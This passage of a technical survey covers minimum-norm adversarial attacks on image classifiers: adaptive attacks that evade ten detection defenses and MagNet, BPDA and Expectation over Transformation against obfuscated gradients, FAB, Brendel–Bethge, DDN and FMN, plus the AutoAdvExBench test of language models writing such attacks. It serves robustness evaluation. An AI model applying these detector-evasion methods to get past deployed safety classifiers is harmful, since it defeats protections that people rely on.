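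A larger κ lengthens the perturbation, so a transferred example gives a looser upper bound on the minimal distance than a good direct attack does. However, it exposes the weakness of a defense that blocks the gradient. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defense test it directly with a strong attack and also show that high-confidence examples from an unprotected network fail against it.

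### Adding a detector to the objective

Several defenses proposed in 2016 and 2017 tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. An attack then has to fool both the classifier and the detector, but the original Carlini–Wagner objective covers only the classifier. An adaptive attack changes its objective or its gradients to suit a particular defense. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, built adaptive attacks for ten detection methods and evaded all of them.

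One method trained a separate network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of the examples that the unmodified L2 attack produced. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier's logits Z with the detector's logit D, which is positive when the detector flags an image, into a classifier with one more class:

logit of the extra class = (D + 1) · (largest Z).

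If the photograph has logits 5, 3 and 1 and D is 0.4, the extra class has a logit of 7, so the combined classifier outputs that class. If D is −0.4, the extra class has a logit of 3 and the classifier outputs cat. The L2 attack can run on this classifier unchanged, because any example classified as an ordinary target class has also passed the detector. Carlini and Wagner made the formula mostly linear in the logits so that a single value of c would work.

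The following table gives the mean L2 distance for six of the ten methods, without the defense and with it.

| Defense | What the attack changed | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images, MNIST | nothing | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network, MNIST | detector as an extra logit | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Detector that reads inner layers, CIFAR-10 | detector as an extra logit | 0.169 → 0.227 |
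| Blurring the image first, MNIST | blur as an extra network layer | no increase |
| Rejecting images unlike the training data, MNIST | penalty for looking unlike it | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Rejecting images with unstable predictions, MNIST | hinge summed over several random networks | 2.05 → 3.68 |

The detector of unstable predictions was the hardest to evade. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this measure of variation to the combined classifier, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. It computed the measure from softmax probabilities, so no single value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the combined classifier, sampled a number of networks with different parts switched off, and minimized the sum of their logit hinges. If every sampled network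 assigns the image to the target class, the predictions vary little and the detector accepts the image.

The second attack succeeded in 98% of cases. On CIFAR-10 it needed a mean distance of 1.1, about five times the distance needed against the undefended network, though the changes were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this defense the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first adaptive attack, they would have concluded that it gave far more protection.

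Some detectors worked only because of quirks in MNIST. One measured unusual weight on the later principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. Carlini and Wagner found that those components mostly correspond to border pixels, which are almost always 0 in natural digits and slightly positive after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The method that compares images with the training data also failed there, because 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals.

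### Attacking a copy of the defense

*MagNet* (2017) proposed a defense trained only on ordinary images, without adversarial examples, to help it generalize across attacks. It uses auto-encoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. A detector rejects an image if the auto-encoder reproduces it badly. A reformer, chosen at random from several, replaces an accepted image with its reconstruction before the classifier sees it. The paper claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier and the general defense but not the auto-encoders' parameters.

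An attacker in this position can train auto-encoders of their own. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 and minimized

‖δ‖₂² + c · (sum of the logit hinges after each reformer) + d · (sum of the amounts by which each detector exceeds its threshold),

searching for c and d together. They set κ to 1 and made their copies of the detectors stricter than the real ones, so that the examples would be more likely to pass the defender's versions. On MNIST 99% of the examples succeeded, at a mean distance of 2.25 compared with 1.64 without the defense. On CIFAR-10 all of them succeeded, and the distance rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

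The same paper broke two other defenses with the L2 attack alone. One trained on images with random noise and limited the network's activations. The other, APE-GAN, passed each image through a network trained to remove perturbations, so the attack included that network when it computed the logits. On average, APE-GAN's "cleaned" images were further from the originals (a distance of 5.8) than the adversarial images were (4.3).

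### Defenses that break the gradient

Distillation caused gradient masking through rounding, and later defenses caused it in other ways. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that necessarily results from a defense's design. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

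Some defenses first process the input with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. In the running example, suppose the classifier first rounds both coordinates to the nearest 0.1. The margin is then constant on each small square, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an unmodified attack cannot leave (1, 0.5). But the nearest adversarial example has hardly moved. Raising x₂ by just over 0.35 makes it round up to 0.9, where the margin is 1 + 3.24 − 4 = 0.24 and the label changes.

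Athalye and colleagues attack such defenses with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the defense unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the problematic step with a similar differentiable function, which can be the identity if the step changes its input very little. For the rounded ellipse, BPDA uses (2, 4), the gradient at the rounded point. One DeepFool step in that direction gives (1.2, 0.9), which rounding leaves unchanged and which has the wrong label. When they also used the approximation in the forward pass, the attack was completely ineffective against one defense and much less effective against another.

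Randomized defenses require a different change to the attack. The gradient for one random draw may not help against the next, so the attack averages the gradients over many draws. Athalye and colleagues call this Expectation over Transformation, and it is similar to the sum over dropout networks in the earlier attack on detectors.

Other defenses run a long optimization to clean each image, and differentiating through every step makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attack can avoid this with a change of variables, searching over z and computing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. It then needs only the gradient of the classifier at h(z).

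These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defenses and to 5% and 9% for two more, within the perturbation limits claimed for each defense. These figures exclude the adversarial training recommended alongside some of the defenses. The seventh defense kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle offers no protection and that imperfections in the defense hindered the theoretically best attack.

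The two defenses without obfuscated gradients, both forms of adversarial training, had 47% and 15% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, though the second faced perturbations only half as large. The attacks on the first did not contradict its published claims.

### Signs that an attack has failed

When a masked gradient stops a minimum-norm attack, the attack either finds nothing or finds a perturbation that is too long. In the first case, the robustness curve counts the input as robust at every radius. In the second, the distance looks like any other result, as JSMA's did on distilled networks. Athalye and colleagues therefore list five signs that gradients may be misleading an attack:

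- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search is stuck in a local minimum.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access, although full access can only help.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of inputs.
- Random sampling inside a ball finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest 10⁵ or more samples.
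- A much larger perturbation limit does not lead to more successes.

The third sign needs no separate test with a minimum-norm attack like Carlini and Wagner's. The attack sets no limit on distance, so any failure to find an adversarial example is a warning. The rounded ellipse would quickly fail the random sampling test, because about one point in ten within distance 0.5 of the start has the wrong label. On images with thousands of input values, random points hit misclassified regions far less often, so finding none is weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

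Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case of gradient masking, and a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. In their first paper on distillation, Carlini and Wagner had advised designers to find out why an existing attack fails and whether a small change could make it work. This takes more work than checking for the signs, but it would have exposed the problem with distillation, where attacks had failed because of the scale of the logits.

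### Asking language models to break defenses

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in a 2020 study and argued that researchers learn more from a defense's code than from its paper. Since breaking one more defense now rarely counts as a research contribution, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could break them.

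The benchmark has 75 defenses, of which 51 are implementations from published research code and 24 are simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness. For each defense, the model gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples within a fixed L∞ budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

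Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 research implementations, though a figure caption in the paper gives 9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 and 11. The agent worked through four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress on the research code shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
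| Make a single gradient step work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Masked gradients caused many of the failures. In one case, the model wrapped a non-differentiable step in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the correct fix. Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

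Attacks on some of these defenses had already been published, so the models might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because success rates were low and did not improve significantly when they gave the model the published attack paper. They also caution that a success in the benchmark does not definitively break a defense, since they may have chosen poor settings for some defenses or simplified them. The results are from early 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

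## Attacks that follow the decision boundary: FAB and Brendel–Bethge

The smallest perturbation always ends on the decision boundary. Gradients also tend to be more reliable there than around the original image, where a confident classifier can mask them. Two attacks from 2019, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) and the Brendel–Bethge attack, therefore search mostly near the boundary. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. The Brendel–Bethge attack is named after its paper's first and last authors. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a third attack, which reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to shorten the perturbation.

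### The steps of FAB

FAB uses DeepFool's linear approximation but doesn't stop when the label changes, and it keeps returning to the original input. It works for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Each step has five parts:

1. Linearize the classifier at the current point and choose the nearest linearized boundary, as DeepFool does. This gives a plane.
2. Find the point of the plane nearest to the current point, among those inside the box. Call it p.
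3. Find the point of the same plane nearest to the original input, again inside the box. Call it p₀.
4. Move to (1 − α)·p + α·p₀, a mixture of the two.
5. If the new point has a wrong label, record it if it is the closest so far. Then move a tenth of the way back toward the original input and continue from there.

If d is the distance from the current point to p, and d₀ the distance from the original input to p₀, the weight in the fourth part is

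α = min( d/(d + d₀), α_max ).

The weight on p₀ is therefore small when the current point is close to the boundary, and it never exceeds α_max. FAB also lengthens both projection steps by a factor η slightly above 1, to help it cross the boundary sooner, and clips the result to the box.

Clipping DeepFool's result to the box, as implementations do, can move the point off the plane. Suppose the coordinates of the running example were pixels with a maximum value of 1. Clipping DeepFool's first step, (1.2, 0.9), gives (1, 0.9), where the linear approximation of the margin is still −0.4. FAB's projection leaves x₁ at 1 and raises x₂ to 1, which puts the point on the plane. On the ellipse, the clipped point still changes the label because f rises faster than its tangent, but a linear classifier would keep the original label. Croce and Hein compute the exact projection in about the time it takes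 to sort the input values. If the plane does not intersect the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to the plane.

After the last step, FAB searches the line between the original input and the closest adversarial example. The margin is f_out > 0 at the adversarial example and f_orig < 0 at the original. If it were linear in between, the boundary would lie a fraction f_out/(f_out − f_orig) of the way back to the original. FAB tries that point and narrows the interval, three times in all. The formula printed in the paper adds the two margins in the denominator, which must be a mistake, since with margins of 0.68 and −2 it would move the point further from the original.

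FAB can then restart from a random point whose distance from the original input is half the length of the best perturbation so far.

### FAB on the ellipse

At the start (1, 0.5) the current point and the original input are the same, so FAB's first step is DeepFool's. Leaving out the extra length η, it leads to (1.2, 0.9), at distance 0.447. DeepFool stops there. If FAB linearizes again at that point, where f is 0.68 and the gradient is (2.4, 7.2), the plane is the line

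2.4x₁ + 7.2x₂ = 8.68.

Projecting the current point onto this line gives (1.172, 0.815), at distance 0.359 from the original point. Projecting the original point gives (1.112, 0.835), at distance 0.353, against the true minimum of 0.350. Both projected points are misclassified. SuperDeepFool's projection from the same current point gave a distance of 0.443, because it uses a parallel line through that point, (1.2, 0.9), instead of the estimated boundary.

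FAB gives p₀ little weight, even though it is the better point here. The linear approximation is accurate only near the current point, and the original input may be far away. In the earlier example that starts outside the ellipse, at (4, 1), the first step leads to (3, 0), where f is 5 and the linearized boundary is the line x₁ = 2.167. Projecting the original point onto this line gives (2.167, 1), where f is still 4.69. Projecting the current point gives (2.167, 0), where f is 0.69, but DeepFool takes this path and never recovers the x₂ it lost. With α = 0.1, FAB moves to (2.167, 0.1), where f is almost as low, at 0.73, and x₂ has begun to rise toward 0.194, its value at the nearest boundary point.

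Starting again from (1, 0.5) with its published settings, FAB first overshoots to (1.21, 0.92) and moves back to (1.189, 0.878). The second step lands on (1.162, 0.815), at distance 0.354 from the starting point, and the final search reduces this distance to 0.353.

### Settings and cost

Croce and Hein used the same settings for all three norms. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they set α_max = 0.1 and η = 1.05. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, they set α_max = 0.05 and η = 1.3. They usually ran 100 steps, with 100 restarts on the two smaller datasets and 10 or fewer on Restricted ImageNet. FAB has no step size to tune because the distance to the plane determines the length of each step.

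Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the final search adds three forward passes per restart. A run with 100 steps and 100 restarts needs 30,300 passes per image. This counts computing the gradients of all the logits as one backward pass, but the time and memory required grow with the number of classes.

For datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet, Croce and Hein propose a targeted version of FAB that always projects onto the boundary between the original class and one fixed target. It needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of classes. The target guides the search, but any misclassification counts as a success. The first target is the most probable wrong class, and each restart moves on to the next most probable. In their work on AutoAttack, which includes FAB, Croce and Hein report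 that the targeted version, aimed at the top ten classes, almost always found more adversarial examples than the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the standard one was almost always better on MNIST.

### FAB against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

The main comparison used three networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10: one trained normally, one trained against L∞ attacks and one trained against L2 attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran with 40 values of c and 10,000 steps for each. The next table gives the mean L2 distance over the images on which each attack succeeded.

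| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, L2-trained | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

DeepFool's perturbations were 13% to more than 300% longer than FAB's. Under L∞ they were 18% to 56% longer. The Carlini–Wagner attack was within 5% of FAB on every network except the L∞-trained MNIST network. At an L2 radius of 2, that network still classified 64.4% of images correctly under Carlini–Wagner, but only 0.2% under FAB.

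The L∞-trained MNIST network accounts for most of FAB's lead over Carlini–Wagner in the summary figures. Averaged over six networks and five radii per network, accuracy was 45.1% under Carlini–Wagner and 35.6% under FAB. Without that network, the averages were 40.9% and 39.6%. Croce and Hein report both sets of averages and regard the network as a case of gradient masking. On that reading, FAB's main advantage over Carlini–Wagner under L2 is that it fails less badly on networks that are hard to attack.

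FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3,691 for Carlini–Wagner. With 10 restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds, and its average accuracy figure was only 0.8 percentage points worse than with 100.

Under L1, FAB found shorter perturbations than EAD on four of the six networks. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, FAB's perturbations averaged 3.36 and EAD's averaged 8.26. On the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, EAD's perturbations were 4% and 1% shorter.

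### Why the scale of the logits doesn't matter

Croce and Hein prove that multiplying the logits by a positive constant, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the adversarial example FAB returns. Rescaling the logits doesn't move FAB's planes, for the same reason that it doesn't change DeepFool's step. The final search uses only a ratio of margins, so the scale cancels there too.

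Croce and Hein tested FAB on a CIFAR-10 network from a 2020 defense that replaced the usual cross-entropy training loss. The defense's designers had claimed 31.4% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Projected gradient descent with cross-entropy left the network with 90.2% accuracy. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

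### Where FAB still fails

Croce and Hein write that FAB does not suffer from gradient masking, but their argument applies only to masking that shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. If a classifier first rounds its input, as in the earlier version of the ellipse, the gradient is exactly zero and FAB has no plane to project onto. It would then need the same kind of adaptation as any other gradient attack.

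FAB also did worse than its competitors on some networks with usable gradients. Its worst case under L∞ was the L∞-trained MNIST network, on which it had done well under L1 and L2. With 100 restarts at a radius of 0.35, FAB reduced the network's accuracy to 23.8%, while projected gradient descent reduced it to 13.8%. With a single start, FAB reduced it to 48.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, projected gradient descent was better on average under L∞ (26.9% accuracy against 27.8% for FAB) and L2 (31.8% against 33.2%), though Croce and Hein had chosen the step sizes for projected gradient descent by a search over several networks and radii. FAB was better under L1.

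In the later benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, FAB was not among the five best attacks under any norm. This may be partly because of its implementation. They point out that FAB's code computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would be enough.

### The Brendel–Bethge attack

FAB approaches the boundary from the original input. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) presented in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, starts on the other side, from an input that the network already misclassifies. This input can be very different from the original, and pure noise often works. A binary search along the line between the two inputs finds a point close to the boundary, and the attack then moves along the boundary toward the original input.

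The idea came from the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. That attack uses only the classifier's decisions. It tries random steps along the boundary, keeps those that leave the input misclassified, and adds a small step toward the original. The Brendel–Bethge attack uses the gradient to find the direction of the boundary instead of trying random steps.

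At each step, it finds the change δ to the current point x that solves

minimize ‖x + δ − x₀‖p

subject to: ∇f(x)·δ = −f(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r, and x + δ in [0, 1]^d.

Here x₀ is the original input. The first constraint keeps the new point on the linearized boundary. The second keeps it in a trust region, the set of points within a radius r of the current point, where the linear approximation should still be good.

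Under L2, if r is large and no pixel reaches a limit, the solution is the projection of the original input onto the linearized boundary. From (1.2, 0.9) on the ellipse, one such step would land on (1.112, 0.835), the point p₀ to which FAB gives a weight of at most a tenth. FAB limits the weight of this projection, while Brendel–Bethge handles the same risk by limiting the length of the step.

To follow a whole run, take (3, 0.5) as the misclassified starting point for the original input (1, 0.5). The line between them crosses the ellipse at (1.732, 0.5). With r = 0.2, the attack then proceeds as follows:

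| Step | Point | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.732, 0.500) | 0.732 |
| 1 | (1.581, 0.631) | 0.595 |
| 2 | (1.404, 0.724) | 0.462 |
| 3 | (1.220, 0.802) | 0.373 |
| 4 | (1.125, 0.829) | 0.352 |
| 5 | (1.112, 0.831) | 0.350 |

The trust region limits the first three steps. After that, the attack can move straight to the projection of the original input, and it converges quickly.

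The result depends on where the attack starts. In the variant with the original input at (0, 0.1), a run that starts from (0, −2) reaches the boundary at (0, −1). The projection of the original input there is (0, −1) itself, so the attack stays at distance 1.1 and misses the boundary point at distance 0.9. Repeating the attack from other starting points reduces this risk.

### What each step costs

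In Brendel's code, *BrendelBethge attacks* (2019), each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the default limit is 100 steps. The code averages the gradient over recent steps, giving the newest one a weight of 0.2. It also aims for a point slightly on the misclassified side of the boundary, going 10% too far when it approaches from the original class and stopping 10% short when it approaches from the misclassified side.

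The solver then finds δ without querying the network. It reduces the L1 problem to a search over two numbers, and the L2 problem to a short calculation that it repeats whenever more pixels reach their limits. These calculations go through every input value, often many times. The attack therefore needs few queries but can still be slow, which probably explains much of its long running time on ImageNet in the L0 tests described earlier.

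The attack needs a misclassified starting point, which is a practical weakness. By default, it tries random noise. According to the usage notes in *brendel bethge attack*, a code repository from the attack's developers, this can fail to produce a misclassified image, and then the attack fails. The notes recommend starting from clean images of other classes instead.

Cinà and colleagues ran Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack with default settings on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded on only 38% to 43% of images, depending on the norm. Under L2 it used an average of 624 forward passes but only 36 backward passes, which suggests that many runs never got past the search for a starting point. The original code crashed if any image in a batch lacked a misclassified start. The attack ranked among the five worst under L1, L2 and L∞, but came close to the best accuracy in the L0 tests, where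 it had a proper starting point.

### Brendel–Bethge against earlier attacks

Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on six networks under L0, L1, L2 and L∞, with and without target classes, and report that it outperformed the best earlier gradient attacks. They did not test DeepFool, which they considered much weaker. Under L2, the attack came close to its final distance after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. Under L∞, it generally overtook projected gradient descent after about 10 queries, including the first few used to find a starting point.

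For these curves, Brendel and colleagues chose the best setting of each attack separately for every network and number of queries, so the curves show what a perfectly tuned attack could do. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) also complained that the attacks' budgets were hard to compare on equal terms.

A separate experiment measured how much tuning matters by comparing each attack with the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found in 1,000 steps, over eight settings and five repetitions. With one setting per network, Brendel–Bethge's results were 4% worse than this reference, and with only one repetition as well, they were 15% to 19% worse. Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent worsened by similar amounts. Using a single setting for all six networks did not worsen Brendel–Bethge's results further, but it worsened Carlini–Wagner's by another 16%. A trust region 100 times too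 large or too small worsened Brendel–Bethge's results by less than 15%, whereas a learning rate wrong by a factor of 10 worsened Carlini–Wagner's by almost 50%.

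## Decoupled direction and norm, and the fast minimum-norm attack

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018 for the L2 norm, runs projected gradient descent but adjusts the perturbation budget after every step instead of keeping it fixed. This avoids both the full minimization that the Carlini–Wagner attack repeats for every value of c and the small geometric problem that the boundary attacks solve at every step. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the adjustable budget to L0, L1 and L∞.

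### How DDN updates the perturbation

A fixed-budget attack has an easier constraint than a minimum-norm attack. It can pull a perturbation back into a ball of radius ε with a simple projection, but no simple projection moves an image to the nearest point with a different label. DDN therefore keeps a current radius ε alongside the perturbation δ, and each iteration updates both:

g = α · ∇J(x + δ) / ‖∇J(x + δ)‖₂

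ε ← (1 − γ) · ε if x + δ has a wrong label, (1 + γ) · ε if it doesn't

δ ← ε · (δ + g) / ‖δ + g‖₂

Here J is the cross-entropy of the correct class, α is the step size and γ is a small constant. The last line places the perturbed image on a sphere of radius ε around the original, and the attack then clips the pixels to their valid range. At the end it returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. A targeted attack uses the cross-entropy of the target class and steps down the gradient instead of up.

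DDN uses the gradient only to set the perturbation's direction, and the predicted label to decide whether to lengthen or shorten it. Because it doesn't combine distance and loss in one objective, it needs no constant c. Each iteration takes one forward pass, which also gives the predicted label, and one backward pass.

Dividing the gradient by its own length also removes two of the problems with cross-entropy described earlier. The gradient can grow by orders of magnitude during the search and the loss has no upper limit, but neither matters because the loss value isn't used to set the radius. Rounding is still a problem, because a gradient rounded to exactly zero has no direction.

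Rescaling δ cancels any part of the step that points along δ, so only the part perpendicular to δ has an effect. When the gradient is parallel to δ, the step has no perpendicular part and the direction of δ stops changing. The perturbation is then perpendicular to the boundary, which is one of the conditions for a minimum.

### DDN on the ellipse

With step size 1, γ = 0.2 and a starting radius of 0.5, the attack from (1, 0.5) proceeds as follows:

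| Iteration | Radius | Point | f | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | (1.268, 1.037) | 1.91 | yes |
| 2 | 0.480 | (1.169, 0.949) | 0.97 | yes |
| 3 | 0.384 | (1.120, 0.865) | 0.25 | yes |
| 4 | 0.307 | (1.095, 0.792) | −0.29 | no |
| 5 | 0.369 | (1.119, 0.849) | 0.13 | yes |
| 6 | 0.295 | (1.093, 0.780) | −0.37 | no |
| 7 | 0.354 | (1.116, 0.834) | 0.03 | yes |

The radius grows at first because the original point has the correct label. After seven iterations the shortest successful perturbation has length 0.354, about 1% more than the true distance of 0.350.

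A success followed by a failure multiplies the radius by 0.8 · 1.2 = 0.96, so the successful radii fall from 0.384 to 0.369 and then 0.354. The next radius would be 0.340, which is too short to reach the ellipse. The attack fails there, increases the radius to 0.408 and starts shrinking it again. It doesn't improve on 0.354 until iteration 27, when it succeeds at 0.353.

The published settings are much finer. Rony and colleagues use γ = 0.05, so that a success and a failure together shrink the radius by only 0.25%, and a starting radius of 1. The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 by cosine annealing, a schedule that changes slowly at the beginning and end of a run and fastest in the middle:

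α_k = α_K + ½ · (α₀ − α_K) · (1 + cos(πk/K)) at iteration k of K.

The choice of γ is based on the way image files store pixels. The smallest possible change to an image moves one value by one grey level, or 1/255. Because the attack rounds the image in every iteration, it has to reach a radius below 1.5/255, or 0.0059, to find such a change. Shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.0059 in 100 iterations requires a γ of about 0.05.

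### DDN against Carlini–Wagner

Rony and colleagues ran DDN with the same settings on every dataset. The 2018 figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack come from the same experiments. The table gives the mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, with the total running time in brackets.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, full search | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
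| MNIST | 1.396 (857 s) | 1.456 (1.5 s) | 1.424 (15 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 (1,793 s) | 0.150 (4.7 s) | 0.148 (48 s) |
| ImageNet | 0.469 (127,756 s) | 0.383 (594 s) | 0.362 (5,934 s) |

With 100 iterations, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner distance on MNIST and found shorter perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though it failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images. It was more than 200 times as fast as Carlini–Wagner on all three datasets. DeepFool remained competitive on ImageNet, where its median distance was 0.27, compared with 0.32 for DDN after 1,000 iterations.

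When iterations are limited, the drawback of searching for c is clearer in targeted attacks. For the hardest target class of each MNIST image, DDN always succeeded within 100 iterations. With the same limit, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 32% of images with a fixed c and on 70% when it divided the iterations among four values of c, even though its settings were tuned to each dataset.

On ImageNet, DDN's mean distance for a random target was 1.03 after 100 iterations and 0.84 after 1,000, compared with the 0.96 Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016. Rony and colleagues quote that figure without rerunning the full targeted attack, so differences in the images may explain part of the gap. DDN also placed first among untargeted attacks in the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where entrants attacked models whose internals they could not see. Rony and colleagues designed it partly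 to be fast enough to use in adversarial training.

### From a sphere to a ball

DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, which works poorly for norms other than L2. Under L0, rescaling is impossible because multiplying a perturbation by a constant doesn't change how many coordinates it alters. Pintor and colleagues add that under sparse norms, which favour changes to few coordinates, rescaling keeps the attack from searching nearby for a good direction. FMN instead allows any perturbation inside the ball of radius ε and projects only those that leave it. The projections below start from δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

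| Norm | Projection | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | keep the ε largest changes | 1 | (0, −0.4, 0) |
| L1 | reduce every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε | 0.5 | (0.2, −0.3, 0) |
| L2 | scale the whole perturbation down | 0.25 | (0.15, −0.2, 0) |
| L∞ | cap each change at ε | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0) |

FMN also changes the rule for the radius, which now has three cases:

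- Until the attack first succeeds, ε = ‖δ‖p + |f| / ‖∇f‖q, where f is the logit margin at the current point. The second term is DeepFool's distance to the linearized boundary, with the dual norm in the denominator.
- After a success, ε shrinks by a factor 1 − γ, or to the length of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.
- After a failure that follows an earlier success, ε grows by a factor 1 + γ.

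The first case removes DDN's arbitrary starting radius. In the later cases, γ falls from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001 on a cosine schedule instead of staying constant, so the radius swings less as the run continues.

The perturbation moves along the gradient of the logit margin, which saturates less than cross-entropy does. Under every norm, FMN divides this gradient by its L2 length and multiplies it by a step size that falls almost to zero. Under L∞, the steps need to be much longer, because a step of L2 length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried starting step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for L∞, and of 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms.

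On the ellipse, the estimate gives a first radius of 2/√20 = 0.447, and FMN's first step under L2 lands on DeepFool's point, (1.2, 0.9). In a run of ten iterations, with γ falling from 0.2 to 0 and the step size from 1 to 0, the radii are 0.447, 0.366, 0.308 (fails), 0.348 (fails), 0.383, 0.357, 0.342 (fails), 0.349 (fails), 0.350 (succeeds) and 0.350. Because the changes in radius shrink, the attack reaches the true distance to three decimals, while DDN's best result after ten iterations was 0.354.

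Under L1, the first radius is 0.5 and the first step, before projection, is (0.447, 0.894). Projection turns it into (0.026, 0.474), so nearly all of the change is already in x₂, the coordinate that the shortest L1 perturbation changes.

FMN can start from the original image or from a misclassified one. If it starts from a misclassified one, it first runs a ten-step binary search along the line between the two images to get close to the boundary. Unlike Brendel–Bethge, it doesn't need a misclassified starting point.

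### FMN's results and time per step

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with earlier attacks on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, giving each attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run. They tuned the attacks both per image, keeping the best of 10 to 16 runs for each, and with a single setting for the whole dataset. The next table gives median distances on a CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues had trained to resist L2 attacks.

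| Norm | FMN, tuned per image | Best other attack, tuned per image | FMN, one setting | Best other attack, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| L1 | 8.26 | 8.62 | 9.52 | 17.13 |
| L2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

With careful tuning, the attacks gave similar results, and FMN's advantage appeared mainly when the same setting had to be used for every image. Under L2, FMN had no advantage over DDN on this network.

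FMN did worse than other attacks on some networks that are hard to attack. On an MNIST network trained for provable L∞ robustness, its median L2 distance was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN, using the best settings for each image. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, Brendel–Bethge found slightly shorter L∞ perturbations than FMN (0.330 against 0.339). Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images slow FMN's first steps. They suggest averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input, but did not test this.

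The time per forward pass, in milliseconds, on an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was:

| Norm | FMN | DDN | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 26.3 | – | – | 46.5 | – |
| L1 | 27.3 | – | – | 32.6 | 84.0 |
| L2 | 24.9 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 84.3 |
| L∞ | 24.8 | – | – | 61.3 | 84.6 |

FMN is therefore two to three times as fast per step as the boundary attacks under L∞, and about as fast as its simpler competitors under L2. FAB is slow partly because it computes a gradient for every class.

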